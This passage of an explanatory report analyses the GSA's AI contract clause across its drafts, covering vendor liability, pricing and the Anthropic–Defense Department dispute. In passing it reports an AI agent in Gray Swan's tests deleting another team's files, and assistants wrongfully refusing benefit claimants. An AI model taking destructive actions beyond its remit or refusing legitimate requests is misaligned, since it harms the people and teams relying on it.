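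The June draft imposed a stricter duty on vendors but more lenient consequences. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), vendors now had to "ensure" compliance instead of making efforts toward it, though GSA removed the reference to diversity. The contracting officer had to cap decommissioning costs in advance. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a vendor would owe those costs only if it received written notice and then failed to fix the problem. The government also had to explain its finding in enough detail for the vendor to respond.

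| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Vendor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy |
| Political neutrality | Required, with diversity programs named as a dogma | Required, with no dogma named | Explicit ban removed, but government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Limit on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage set by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |
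| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |

GSA therefore kept the liability for decommissioning costs, even though it cut the list of principles that the liability was meant to enforce. Will reports that the 25% limit applies after a termination for cause, but doesn't specify which failures make a vendor liable. If any termination for cause makes a vendor liable, the final clause covers more failures than the drafts did, including serious data breaches. If GSA kept a narrower trigger, a vendor might owe nothing extra for most failures. An agency could avoid this dispute if its own order listed the failures that make a vendor liable.

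Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles when asked. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law expert at George Washington University, thinks GSA's changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

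McSherry's objection would apply to any severity class. A vendor can't estimate how often it will commit a failure that nobody has defined, so it can't sensibly price the risk. Officials could also stretch the definition to punish a vendor they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says the final wording leaves some room for that kind of pressure, but less than before.

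### Wrong answers and unsafe actions

The March draft covered factual errors, because truthfulness was one of the principles. But a vendor would pay only if the government ended the contract, and then it would pay for removing the system. People who had received wrong answers would get nothing, and the vendor would owe the same amount whether the assistant had wrongly refused 20 people or 2,000.

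The principles cover unsafe actions less well. An agent that deletes another team's files, as one did in Gray Swan's tests, hasn't said anything false or taken a political position. The agency would therefore have had trouble charging decommissioning costs under that draft, even if the deletion did far more harm than a biased answer.

The table shows how the final clause treats different problems.

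| Problem | Main consequence in the clause |
|---|---|
| Material violation, such as misuse of government data | Notice within 72 hours |
| Change that makes answers less truthful or weakens guardrails | Notice within seven days of identifying it |
| One wrong answer | No set payment or notice |
| Unsafe action by an agent | No set payment, though the agency can examine the agent's recorded steps and suspend it |

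The clause doesn't set a financial penalty for each of these, but an agency can still use ordinary contract remedies for any of them, such as rejecting the work or ending the contract.

Suppose the benefits contract is a single federal order worth $600,000 a year. The 25% limit on decommissioning costs would be $150,000, which equals the harm from 150 wrongful refusals. That is more than the $90,000 a year the vendor could owe under the example's monthly cap, but the vendor would owe it only once, at the end of the contract, and only if removing the system cost that much. Until the agency seriously considers termination, the vendor saves nothing by preventing one more wrongful refusal. Charging the vendor for decommissioning does have a legal advantage over severity weights, because the charge repays a real expense and so shouldn't conflict with the federal rule against using agreed damages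 as punishment.

The European Union's model clauses for public purchases of AI also set no penalties for failure. They cover matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy, and the buyer and supplier can write the required accuracy levels into an annex. But the clauses are meant to be attached to a fuller contract, and they contain no terms on payment or liability. A European benefits agency could use them to set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, but it would have to write its own penalty for exceeding that rate.

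### Industry's objections

Vendors complained mainly that the drafts would make them responsible for models they didn't control. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called this "irrational" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried instead that the duties would reach developers who publish free models and have no relationship with the government. Both comments appear in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts.

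Nvidia made the strong objection that a developer can't protect government data it never sees, and may not even know that an agency is using its model. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called these duties unworkable. GSA largely accepted the point by limiting the clause to subcontractors that handle government data.

Palantir's argument is only partly right. A company that builds on someone else's model can't guarantee the model's political neutrality, which depends heavily on training. But the company chose the model, and filters and human review can prevent most wrongful refusals without changing it. GSA kept the main vendor responsible for carrying out the clause.

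Vendors also objected to secret tests. BSA, a software-industry group, asked the government to use widely available methods instead of undisclosed ones, and to require only commercially reasonable efforts to follow the principles. Secrecy helps keep vendors from tuning their systems to pass the tests, but a vendor that may lose money over a result needs to be able to challenge it. The June draft offered a reasonable compromise by letting the government keep its tests secret until it used the results to take action against a vendor for bias.

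In comments on the March draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell to the government, suggested sorting AI into three tiers and applying the clause only to core use, in which AI produces the work or makes decisions itself. The other two tiers were incidental use, which covers AI built into ordinary commercial tools, and supporting use, which covers AI that helps people produce the work.

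GSA instead divided products only into covered and not covered. The tiers would have been a good starting point for severity classes, since a mistake in a draft that an official will check is usually less serious than the same mistake in a final decision. A document tool and an agent that decides claims could then have had different duties under the same clause.

GSA gave up more on model behavior than on data. It weakened the duty to be truthful from "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" and the duty to provide testing tools to one of best efforts. Vendors still have to delete government data at the end of a contract, and Anex-Ries says the final clause is a stronger foundation for protecting data than the drafts were. Data protection is easier for vendors to promise because they can control access to files much better than they can control what a model says.

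### When the fee is almost nothing

Penalties based on fees are also small when the government pays little. Since 2025, GSA has negotiated discounts for federal agencies through its OneGov program, and the first AI deals were nearly free. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per user until the end of October 2026. Google was offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency until November 15 (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

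At $1 per user, an agency with 1,000 users pays $1,000. If penalties were capped at 15% of the fee, as in the benefits example, the vendor could owe at most $150, while a single wrongful refusal does $1,000 of harm. The 25% limit on decommissioning costs would be $250, or about 12 cents for the Gemini deal.

An agency could set penalties in dollars instead, but a company that is giving its product away would have little reason to accept them. Vendors probably didn't sign such deals for the fee. If two million federal employees each had a $1 Claude account, Anthropic would have earned $2 million, a tiny fraction of its billions of dollars in annual revenue. Vendors had more to gain from later sales to agencies that had come to rely on their products.

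The threat of not renewing was therefore worth much more than any service credit, at least at first. That threat weakens as staff get used to a product, and Wilkinson reports that agencies have been struggling with their dependence on promotional prices.

These prices are now ending. On October 27 GSA announced that agencies would pay for Claude according to how much text it processes, at a 40% discount and with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had made a similar change in September. If the benefits agency's use would normally cost $50,000 a month, it would pay $30,000, and a 15% cap would limit penalties to $4,500.

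Usage pricing also strengthens the government's right to suspend a model, because the vendor's income stops when the agency stops using the model. By contrast, a vendor paid a flat fee in advance may already have its money when it is suspended. Because there is no minimum purchase, an agency that has a second model ready can move its work there without waiting for the contract to end.

But usage pricing doesn't reward correct answers. If a caseworker must ask the same question three times to get the right answer, the vendor charges for all three. Agencies may also find their bills hard to predict, a problem the research firms Gartner and Forrester have both raised. An agency could reduce the first problem by comparing models on cost per correct answer, which would show the full cost of a cheap but unreliable model.

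### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The government has put far stronger pressure on one AI company, Anthropic, over how customers may use its models. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. When the two sides failed to agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

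The Defense Department also removed Anthropic from its supply chain, and the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, has backed that decision. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* explains that the court read a supply-chain security law broadly. Wilkinson said the legal battle was ongoing in late October, but that Anthropic's relationship with officials elsewhere in the government appeared solid. By then, GSA was expanding its agreement for Claude, and the Department of Health and Human Services had given Anthropic a contract without competition.

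Exclusion can cost a vendor much more than its direct sales to the government, because defense contractors may stop buying from it too. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised other defense contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Such losses would be far larger than any single agency's service credits.

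Even so, the threat didn't make Anthropic accept the department's terms. A company may refuse a demand that conflicts with its principles or reputation, whatever it stands to lose. It would be easier to ask vendors for fewer wrong answers, because they want that too and any dispute would mostly be about cost.

Exclusion is also a poor tool for routine failures. The government can't scale it to the severity of an error, and it would lose a useful supplier each time. Law360 suggests that the ruling may make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department, and a vendor afraid of losing all its federal business may also hesitate to report its own mistakes.

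GSA's March draft, published soon after the Anthropic dispute, would have given the government a license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred systems from refusing to answer on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, although vendors would not have had to retrain their models. A refusal could therefore have broken the contract even if the vendor had a safety reason for it. The term might also have applied to a filter that held back doubtful eligibility answers until a caseworker had checked them. GSA removed both provisions in June.
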